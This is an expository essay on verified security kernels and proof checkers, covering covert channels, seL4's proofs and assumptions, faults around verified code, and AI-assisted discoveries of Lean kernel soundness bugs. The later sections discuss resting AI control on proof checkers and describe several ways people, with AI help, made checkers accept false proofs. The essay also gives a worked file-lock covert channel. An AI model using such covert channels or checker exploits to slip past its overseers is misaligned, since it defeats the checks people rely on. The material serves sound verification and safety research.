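The growth happened partly because ordinary work kept requiring exceptions. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of a print spooler, the program that holds documents until the printer is free. The spooler must read Top Secret documents, so it runs at Top Secret. An Unclassified user's waiting document is marked Unclassified so that the user can check the job's progress. The spooler should delete the document after printing it, but deletion counts as writing, and a Top Secret program may not write to an Unclassified file. Without an exemption for the spooler, old print files accumulate on the disk.

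Designers called a program with such an exemption a trusted process. In KSOS these included the print spoolers, the backup programs and parts of the network software. Any of them could leak secrets if it was faulty or an attacker took it over, so all of them belonged to the trusted computing base. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), the first system to receive an A1 rating, had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and another 10,000 in trusted software outside it, so the kernel was only about half of the code that its security depended on.

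Verifying the trusted processes was also harder in principle. The kernel had to enforce two general rules, but a spooler had its own requirements, such as printing the correct classification on each job's cover page and never mixing pages from two jobs. The security models of the time could not express such requirements, and Rushby complained that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove".

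His most telling example is the ACCAT Guard, a message filter built on KSOS that connected a highly classified computer system to a less classified one. Messages could travel up freely, but a security officer had to read and approve every message going down. Since the KSOS kernel forbade all downward traffic, those messages had to pass through trusted processes designed to bypass that rule. Verifying these processes took far more resources than planned. The kernel could still prevent other programs on the machine from bypassing the officer, but it played no part in deciding which messages to send down, and the filter's security depended most on that decision.

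### Covert channels

Trusted processes were exceptions that the designers had chosen, but covert channels passed information in ways the security model did not describe. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a file lock, a common mechanism that stops one program from changing a file while another is reading it.

Suppose a Trojan horse with Top Secret access wants to send the letter K to an Unclassified program. Computers commonly store K as the eight bits 01001011. Both programs can read the system clock, and both may use a certain Unclassified file. At each tick, the Trojan horse opens the file for reading to send a 1, or leaves it closed to send a 0. The Unclassified program tries to write to the file and notes whether the lock stops it:

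| Clock tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan horse | closed | open | closed | closed | open | closed | open | open |
| Attempt to write | works | fails | works | works | fails | works | fails | fails |
| Bit received | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither program breaks a rule, because the Trojan horse may read a file below its own level and the other program may write to a file at its own level. The information travels through the state of the lock, which the model does not treat as a file. At ten ticks a second, a page of 2,000 characters would take 27 minutes to leak, and a 128-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds.

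In the terms used earlier, this is an assumption failure. The kernel enforces its rules perfectly, but they are sufficient only if information moves solely through the objects the model describes. Any shared resource can carry information outside those objects. Walker mentions the number of free pages on a disk, which one program can change and another can check. A program can also signal by keeping the processor busy until a certain moment, which another program can detect from when its own turn comes.

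Designers could close some channels by giving each level its own copy of a resource, but this often slowed the system badly for legitimate users. The team that built a security kernel for IBM's System/370 computers concluded that it could at best reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths". One of the customers Walker describes would accept leaks at about the speed of a teletype, but not a line printer. A common teletype of the period printed ten characters a second, fast enough to leak the 128-bit key in under two seconds. Speed limits that protect a large archive well therefore give a short secret almost no protection.

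### Rushby's separation kernel

Rushby blamed these troubles on making a central kernel enforce one security policy on every part of a system, rather than on the individual kernels. He thought this was a mistake because a spooler, a file store and a message filter each need different rules. He proposed that designers start by imagining a system in which every component sits in its own box and a few cables connect the boxes. They then ask which boxes could cause a leak and what each of those must do to prevent it.

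Rushby's main illustration is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a public network. A box called red receives the messages from the computer and passes them through an encryption unit to a second box, called black, which sends them out. Red must also send black each message's destination address, which travels on a second cable that bypasses the encryption unit. Red's software is too complex to verify, and it might send secret text down this cable. Rushby therefore puts a small program called a censor on the cable to let through only data in the rigid format of a legitimate address. The censor is then the only software in the device with a security-critical task.

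Separate boxes are expensive, so Rushby suggested running all the components on one processor under a separation kernel. The kernel doesn't handle classifications, files or printers. It keeps the components apart as if they were in separate boxes and lets them communicate only through the connections in the design. One proof can then show that the kernel isolates the components and another that the censor works correctly, with neither depending on the details of the other.

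A separation kernel can be simpler than its predecessors because it needs no exemptions, but other parts of the system still have to make the difficult decisions. Rushby conceded that the red component could still leak some information through the censor by its choice of addresses and formats, though a fairly simple censor could keep the rate acceptably low. In a general-purpose system, the file store and the printing service would still need verification and would still depend on each other. He argued that his design at least made those dependencies visible. Running the components on one processor also means that they share hardware again, which gives them ways to signal to each other through timing.

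### Why the kernels disappeared

The usual commercial explanation is that few people wanted to buy highly secure systems. Steven Lipner, the manager who cancelled DEC's kernel, concluded that it would lose money. The figures in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Only four were at A1 and eleven at the next two classes down. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never recovered its costs. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with the class below.

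Slow development and evaluation also made secure systems harder to sell. Blacker, a set of security devices for a military network, earned its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. By the time DEC's kernel was ready for testing, the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer ones. The kernel also lacked support for Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers in an office, and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations. Government buyers who had asked for strong security often waived the requirement and bought something cheaper and more modern. Low sales raised the price of secure systems further, and US export controls blocked many foreign sales.

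Weak demand explains the outcome of DEC's kernel well, since the kernel worked and its testers liked it. It cannot explain why the UCLA and SRI teams left their proofs unfinished, because neither was waiting for customers. Demand was also weak partly for technical reasons. Verification added years to development, and the security model could make products unpleasant to use. According to Lipner, the Naval Research Laboratory found an email system based on Bell and LaPadula's model almost unusable.

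None of the four projects had a completely verified kernel, so they never tested whether one would withstand attack. The first general-purpose kernel with such a proof was seL4, in 2009. Lipner reports that by the late 1990s, products with official security ratings fared no better against attackers than unrated ones. But nearly all the rated products were in the lower classes, which required no proof, so their record is poor evidence about kernels like SCOMP.

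The premise that the guard is small fits this history worst. MITRE's 1,000 instructions were enough for a demonstration, but SCOMP needed 20 times as much trusted code and DEC's kernel about 50 times as much. The premise that people can check a small thing completely fits better, because specialists finished a proof of a 4,000-line program with the tools of the early 1980s.

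## What a proof about a small program covers

Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA designed seL4 as a microkernel, which means it contains only the functions that need the processor's full privileges, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and the kernel confines each to its own memory.

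*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, a readable form of the processor's instructions. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, with nine spent on general tools and eleven on proving seL4 itself. Designing, writing and testing the kernel took two and a half person-years.

Eleven person-years for 8,700 lines comes to about three lines a day, assuming 250 working days a year. Specialists in the early 1980s managed two to six lines a day on the Encrypted Packet Interface. The comparison is rough, because a kernel's parts depend more on one another, but it suggests that better tools made larger proofs possible without greatly reducing the work per line.

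### From specification to machine code

The proof compares three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, shows how they differ:

1. The abstract specification states what the kernel does. Its scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or none.
2. The executable specification states how. Its scheduler goes through a set of queues, starting with the highest priority, and takes the first program that is ready.
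3. The C code does the same with pointers and tightly packed data, so that it runs fast.

Klein and colleagues proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one forbids. Let R(σ, s) mean that the higher-level state σ and the lower-level state s represent the same situation. For every step that the lower level can take, they had to prove:

If R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

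So if the C code switches to program 7, the executable specification must also switch to program 7, and program 7 must be among those that the abstract specification allows. Because refinement carries over from one level to the next, the C code satisfies the abstract specification. In the model, programs above the kernel can make any change to the memory they can reach, so the result holds for malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

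Two later proofs extended the original one. One covers the step from C code to machine instructions. The original proof assumed that the compiler, which performs this translation, made no mistakes. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. For some types of processor, separate tools now prove that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code should.

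The other extension covers the specification itself, because a kernel can follow a bad specification perfectly. The team proved that a kernel that follows this specification can stop one program from reading or changing another's data or taking its resources without permission.

The abstract specification is 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, so finding out exactly what the team proved takes a lot of reading. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

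### What the proof rules out

Klein and colleagues illustrate the advantage of proof over testing with one line of code that divides x by y if x < y and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, execute every part of it without error. But the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1. A tester would soon think of that case in a one-line program, but would not think of every such case in a kernel.

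If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out all faults of this sort in the C code. The kernel cannot crash, freeze during a request, divide by zero, follow an invalid pointer or write past the end of a buffer, which is the usual way for an attacker to insert code. It also checks everything other programs send it, so a malformed request produces an error message and does no damage.

Proving that the C code matched the executable specification exposed 160 bugs, only 16 of which the team also found by testing, early use or automated code analysis. That is 18 bugs per thousand lines, even though experts wrote the code from a very detailed specification. Most were typing errors, misreadings or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The earlier estimate of one fault per thousand lines may therefore be too low for a new guard that nobody has tested much.

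The proof also makes the kernel harder to change. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke rules that the rest of the kernel relied on. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Dividing a program into independent modules can reduce that effort, but the functions of a minimal kernel depend on each other too closely to separate.

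### What the proof assumes

The project publishes its remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and control some of the hardware, are correct.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state.
- **Hardware.** The processor and memory work as documented. An attack called Rowhammer breaks this assumption by accessing some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change.
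- **Direct memory access.** No device overwrites the kernel's memory. As on the PDP-11, devices can often write to memory directly, so someone must verify their drivers or restrict them with extra hardware.
- **Timing.** The proof of confidentiality covers information that programs pass through the kernel's stored data. It does not cover signals in how long operations take, including those that arise inside the processor.

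There is about one unproved line of assembly or boot code for every six lines that the proof covers. The project's developers argue that a list like this helps because it narrows the search for faults from many thousands of lines to a few specific places. That is true as long as the list is complete and accurate.

In November 2012 researchers finished a proof that seL4 could keep programs from leaking information to each other. They warned that the proof would not cover any channel through a part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Murray and van Oorschot recount that Anna Lyons found such a channel within a month of this warning. ARM processors keep a record of whether a program has reserved a location in memory, and seL4 did not clear the record when it switched programs. One program could therefore signal the next by setting the record, much as the Trojan horse signalled with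 a file lock. The theorem was still true of the team's model of the processor, but the model was inaccurate because it left the record out.

The same theorem requires users to turn off device interrupts, the signals hardware sends when it needs a program to respond. Drivers then have to keep checking their devices, which Murray and van Oorschot call a severe restriction for many users. If users turn interrupts back on, they lose that guarantee, even though the kernel is the same.

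### seL4 in 2026

The kernel now has between 10,000 and 12,000 lines, and Heiser estimates that the proofs have well over a million. The proofs still apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most computers now have several. The proof for a version that can guarantee processor time to urgent tasks is due in 2027. The *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* report that the security proofs now extend to 64-bit ARM processors and researchers are still working on a proof about timing channels.

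The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production electric cars since 2024. At a hacking conference in 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited people to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. One public contest is modest evidence of security, because nobody knows how hard the best attackers tried.

### What a small kernel would do for Linux

In *The Jury Is In* (2018), Biggs, Lee and Heiser tried to measure how much security a small kernel provides. The Linux kernel has about 26 million lines of code, all running with full privileges, so a flaw in any driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated as critical in late 2017 and imagined an operating system with the same functions built on seL4, running a faultless application that needs the network, stored files and the screen.

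Two of them independently judged what each vulnerability would still let an attacker do to that application, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little documentation to classify. The other 112 came out as follows:

| Effect of the new design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removes the danger to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it only if the kernel also has a proof | 12 | 11% |
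| Leaves the attacker able only to stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| Leaves the attacker able to read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

A driver for wireless accessories is one of the 33. An attacker could send it a malformed packet and overwrite the Linux kernel's memory, but a driver running as a separate program could not reach that memory. One of the five unaffected cases is a phone's touchscreen driver. It needs access to an internal connection that an attacker can use to replace the software that starts the phone and take control before any kernel runs.

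By this count, 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. Most of that benefit comes from putting services in separate compartments, which a small kernel makes possible. The proof removes only another 11%. Neither fully addresses the 38%, because even a perfect kernel cannot protect data that an application entrusts to a faulty file system.

The study is a thought experiment about a hypothetical operating system, by people from the group behind seL4. It assumes an application designed to trust other services as little as possible, for example by encrypting its files. The researchers acknowledge that most current applications would not meet that condition. The percentages are also shares of vulnerabilities, not attacks, and an attacker may need only one of the vulnerabilities that remain. Still, the gap between 4% and 100% is too wide for a few generous judgements to explain.

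### Faults around the proved code

Failures in other verified software show what tends to go wrong after a proof is complete. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and tested it with tools that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors.

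They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a user could smuggle in a second command by putting a line break in the first. When a Verdi server restarted after a crash, it tried to open its saved data and, if that failed for any reason, assumed there was none. It could then answer as if earlier requests had never happened. The ten-line program for cutting a server's power made the same mistake with its STOP file.

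Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The last two were in specifications. The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, short enough to read in an afternoon.

One of the eleven is hard to classify. A Verdi server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function from the proved code ran out of memory. This is an assumption failure, because the function's logic was correct but the proof did not account for how much memory it would need.

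The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including in the protocols, the complex rules by which the servers agree on their data. They found none in the protocols, whereas mature systems without proofs have had many protocol bugs.

The best comparison between proved and unproved code comes from compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by generating random C programs. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

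One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its output behaves as the C program should. Csmith found bugs in CompCert too, but they were in the unproved front end, which reads the program. It found none in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, although all the other compilers had bugs there. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code, despite using about six years of processor time. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes them calling this result "striking".

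A more recent case is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, a blogger had an AI agent attack the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs to see what makes it fail. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the proved code and two faults outside it.

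One fault was in the ZIP archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser used the size listed in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but a 64-bit number cannot exceed 2^64 − 1 and starts again from zero after that. If an archive's declared size is 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more than that. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Tether's monitor depends on the same runtime.

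### Faults in the specification

IronFleet, one of the three distributed systems, shows how a specification can be too weak. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server that receives "add 10 to the balance" needs to recognise a duplicate. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and had not promised the feature. Whether or not the gap was a bug, a user could have wrongly assumed that "verified" covered the handling of duplicate messages.

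A dispute in 2026 concerned a specification that was wrong. It began in November 2025, when a user reported that libcrux, a cryptography library from the company Cryspen, produced different keys from the same starting data on different computers. The cause was unproved code for processors that lack certain instructions. In February, *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), from the firm Symbolic Software, described this fault and several new ones. The worst was in a related library, where a message counter could return to zero after 4.3 billion messages and reuse values that must never repeat.

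Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that the libcrux faults he discussed were in unproved wrappers and substitute code, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He added that libcrux was a young library and that its documentation listed which modules had proofs. He had seen the same pattern of faults in HACL*, an older verified library. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in its specifications, and users had more often found errors in the small amount of unproved C code around it.

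Symbolic Software then examined the specifications and proofs themselves. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. One was in a rounding step that turns a number y of d bits into 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half the divisor before it divides and drops the remainder. For d = 4 and y = 1, the divisor is 16:

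- Correct: (3329 + 8) / 16, which gives 208.
- Cryspen's specification: (3329 + 1664) / 16, which gives 312.

The number 1664 belongs in the opposite operation, which divides by 3329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. The program that users run had the right formula. Nobody noticed the contradiction because the project's build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The same practice hid a false lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation still listed these modules as verified.

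Since the code was right and the specification wrong, any real attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the error. Symbolic Software argues instead that even complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The worse problem was that nobody ran the check of the code against the specification. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification of all the code, which is hard to reconcile with default settings that skipped some of it.

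*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later listed thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, reports that one of the nine made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. The three ML-KEM errors could mislead an auditor but did not change what the program computed. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as later conceding that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the company's security warnings.

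### The pattern, and whether it reflects where people looked

The studies of the distributed systems, lean-zip and Cryspen's libraries found 31 faults in all. Six were in specifications or proofs, 25 were in the surroundings, and none was in the logic of the proved code.

That zero is partly a matter of definition. If a proof is valid, the code meets its specification, so people will attribute any failure to the specification or to something outside the code. Showing that proofs help therefore requires a comparison with similar code that has no proof. CompCert's middle stages allow one, because the same random programs exposed bugs in those stages of every rival compiler. The distributed protocols allow another.

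seL4 provides a third, with the same developers on both sides. seL4's own account of its proofs reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in configurations without a proof, such as the multicore version, and in the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

A random program passes through every stage of a compiler, proved or not, so CompCert's faults did not turn up outside the proved code just because people looked for them there. That explanation is also weak for the distributed systems, where the researchers deliberately searched for protocol bugs. In the lean-zip test, the blogger removed the theorems and documentation beforehand, so the agent did not know that the code had a proof. But the agent's tools mainly detected crashes and memory errors, which Lean prevents in most programs even without a special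 proof. They might have missed a wrong result.

The objection is stronger in other cases. seL4's developers write many of their tests specifically for the unproved parts, which raises the number of defects they find there. Symbolic Software deliberately looked for the limits of Cryspen's proofs, so its counts of nine and four don't fairly represent the libraries' faults. Fonseca and colleagues, however, left operating systems and hardware out of their study, so their count may understate the share of faults that lie outside the proved code.

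These biases affect the proportions, but they do not explain why other compilers failed where CompCert did not. A team that has proved that a 300-line guard meets its specification can reasonably stop searching those lines for bugs. It should instead search the code that supplies the guard's input and carries out its decisions, even if that code is shorter. It should also have someone else check that the specification describes the harm the team wants to prevent.

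## Proof checkers tested by AI attackers

Every machine-checked proof depends on the program that checked it. If that program accepts a false statement, a team may trust a faulty guard. To limit this risk, designers of proof software have a large program search for a proof and a small one, called a kernel, check the result. Nobody needs to trust the search program, because the kernel acts as a guard on it.

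In 2026 the search program was often an AI system. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines, which would take one person about 43 working years to read at 150 lines an hour, so anyone who relies on it is relying on the kernel.

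### How a small program checks a large proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Suppose h proves "if it is raining, the street is wet" and r proves "it is raining". The expression `h r`, which applies h to r, then proves "the street is wet". To check it, the kernel works out which type h requires and confirms that r has it. If r proved "it is snowing", the kernel would reject the expression. A long proof consists of a vast number of such steps, and the kernel checks that each one follows one of a limited set of rules, regardless of how the search program found it.

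A fault that lets a proof checker accept a false statement is called a soundness bug. One such bug can be enough to make the whole system unreliable, because anything follows from a contradiction. People who attack a kernel therefore try to make it accept a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof.

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, as Lean does, if a small independent program can check its proofs. This requires the assistant to store each proof in full. Paulson explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that someone who completely distrusts a proof can then write their own checker and trust only that checker and the logic.

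The LCF design, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, does not store proofs. They had filled the memory of Milner's earlier system, which ran on a computer with little more than a megabyte. In the new system, a theorem was a special kind of value that only the kernel's functions could create. One function might take the theorems "if P, then Q" and "P" and return the theorem "Q". The programming language prevented any other code from making a theorem, so the system could forget each step once it was done. The drawback is that a sceptic has no record to check and must trust the kernel. Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4, uses the LCF design. It has had soundness bugs too, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

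The kernel of HOL Light, another LCF system, has about 500 lines. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, has under 5,000. This is partly because Lean's logic requires a kernel to evaluate recursive functions and generate rules for new data types, while HOL Light leaves these jobs to code outside its kernel.

Lean's official kernel has also gained features. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel for speed, adding arithmetic on very large numbers, "nested" data types (types defined using other types) and a direct way to read one field of a data structure. The extensions introduced some soundness bugs, and all three features caused trouble again in 2026.

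### Proposals to rest AI safety on a checker

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves by demanding proofs. The AI would write a program together with a proof that it meets a safety specification, and people would run the program only if a checker accepted the proof. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because checking the proof would not take superhuman ability, even though finding it might.

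In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of similar designs, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". Each has a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

Andrew Dickson objected the same year that the hard part is modelling the world, not checking the proof. For example, a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body, and nobody has an accurate enough one. The objection seems right, because the world model is part of the trusted computing base and may be far larger than the checker.

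A formal statement can differ from the intended claim even in pure mathematics, where there is no physical world to model. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version requires p + q − n to be zero, which looks equivalent to p + q = n. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0, and p = q = 3 satisfies the requirement for every even n from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

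A correct formal proof may also differ from the argument that people read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean theorem is still proved, but this does not confirm the written argument.

### The first searches with AI models

Dickson's objection would hold even if checkers were perfect. In 2026, people used AI models to look for flaws in them. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant with a logic similar to Lean's. It found two in Nanoda, one in lean4lean (Carneiro's checker, written in Lean) and none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that independent kernels would catch each other's bugs, since a cheat would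 need a single false proof that all of them accepted.

The official kernel's clean result did not last. In July Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. An attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where blunter ways of cheating already existed. For proofs that may be dishonest, the Lean team recommends a tool called Comparator, which keeps such code away from the kernel:

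1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator runs the submitted code in a sandbox and exports its definitions and proofs as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, Comparator compares the exported statement with the trusted one, and a kernel checks the exported proof.

Hulin's bug did not affect Comparator. The next one did.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

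On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that both Lean's official kernel and Nanoda accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces the bug to how the kernel handles nested data types. A type can take an argument, as "list" takes "numbers" in "list of numbers". To process a nested type, the kernel builds a simplified auxiliary version of it. If the stored data never used an argument, the auxiliary version dropped that argument before the kernel had checked its type, as if the kernel had accepted `h r` without checking `r`.

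Nanoda did check that argument, but an older version had an unrelated bug. When an expression read a field from a data structure, Nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The false proof put an expression that exploited this bug in the argument that the official kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda.

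De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep every checker up to date. That is fair, but the case also shows that a second kernel may add little independence. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code. One person with an AI model also managed to combine two bugs, which independent checking was supposed to make hard.

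On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it, and the Lean team pushed a fix an hour later. Some people suggested restricting the Lean feature that the false proof had used to reach the kernel. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can bypass that feature by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject a bad proof however it gets there, just as Anderson's monitor has to withstand any program a user might write.

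### OpenAI's search of the kernel

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Nanoda caught all the mistakes in the first batch. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists one of them as a soundness bug that could get past Comparator if nobody also ran an external checker. OpenAI's internal models later found three more ways to prove False, according to the same reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

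One involved a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses that they are. It might find that A equals B and B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel recorded groups of expressions it had found equal, which let it treat A and C as equal too. But it checked this record only when the two expressions had the same hash, a short number computed from an expression's contents.

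Irrelevant details that altered the hash could therefore change the kernel's answer. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an attack using expressions whose hashes matched in one stage of processing a data type and differed in the next. The kernel then generated a rule that supplied three arguments where the type required four, which led to a contradiction. The developers replaced the grouped record with one that stores only the exact pairs already compared.

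Another route began when the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a logical statement. The kernel treated the expression as though it were not one instead of rejecting it, and so skipped a restriction on reading data out of proofs. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is meant to prevent this kind of error. Nanoda had the same fault.

The last route was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the 32-bit counter past its limit, making the runtime discard an object the kernel still needed.

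The kernels compare as follows:

| Route to a false proof | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | Accepted | Old version accepted, through another bug | Had the same bug |
| Hash collision | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Skipped restriction on reading data | Accepted | Accepted | Probably unaffected |
| Overflowing counter | Accepted | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

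Any version of Nanoda would have stopped two of these four attacks, and an updated version would have stopped a third. That is a substantial benefit from fewer than 5,000 lines of code, but an attacker who knew of the fault that both programs shared could have used it to defeat them both. Estimating how much protection several safeguards give when their failures are related requires a separate calculation.

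The speed features that Carneiro listed account for much of this trouble. Nested types led to the Collatz bug, and reading fields was involved in both Nanoda's own bug and the fault Nanoda shared with Lean. Lean uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on large numbers. It no longer builds with older versions of GMP because their bugs could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

### A fault in compiled code

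Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault outside the kernel. The security company's researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. By evaluating the same expression both ways, the researchers "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

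The trick works only if a proof uses compiled code as evidence, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean reports this as an extra axiom, so a careful reader can notice it. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. Even a perfect proof of the kernel would not have ruled out this fault or the runtime fault in the lean-zip test.

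### More kernels, some with proofs

In October, Lean began shipping with four additional kernels, and one command now rechecks a proof with all of them, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. They include Nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, which is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent or something the program depends on fails.

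Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which looks circular because a soundness bug in the kernel could in principle have let a false proof about con-leche through. But the proof would have to exploit such a bug, and people can recheck it with other kernels. Faults in the compiler and runtime, which con-leche shares with every other Lean program, are a more practical worry. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a separate tool helped prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's runtime is unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's, so using both checkers protects against faults that con-leche's own proof does not cover.

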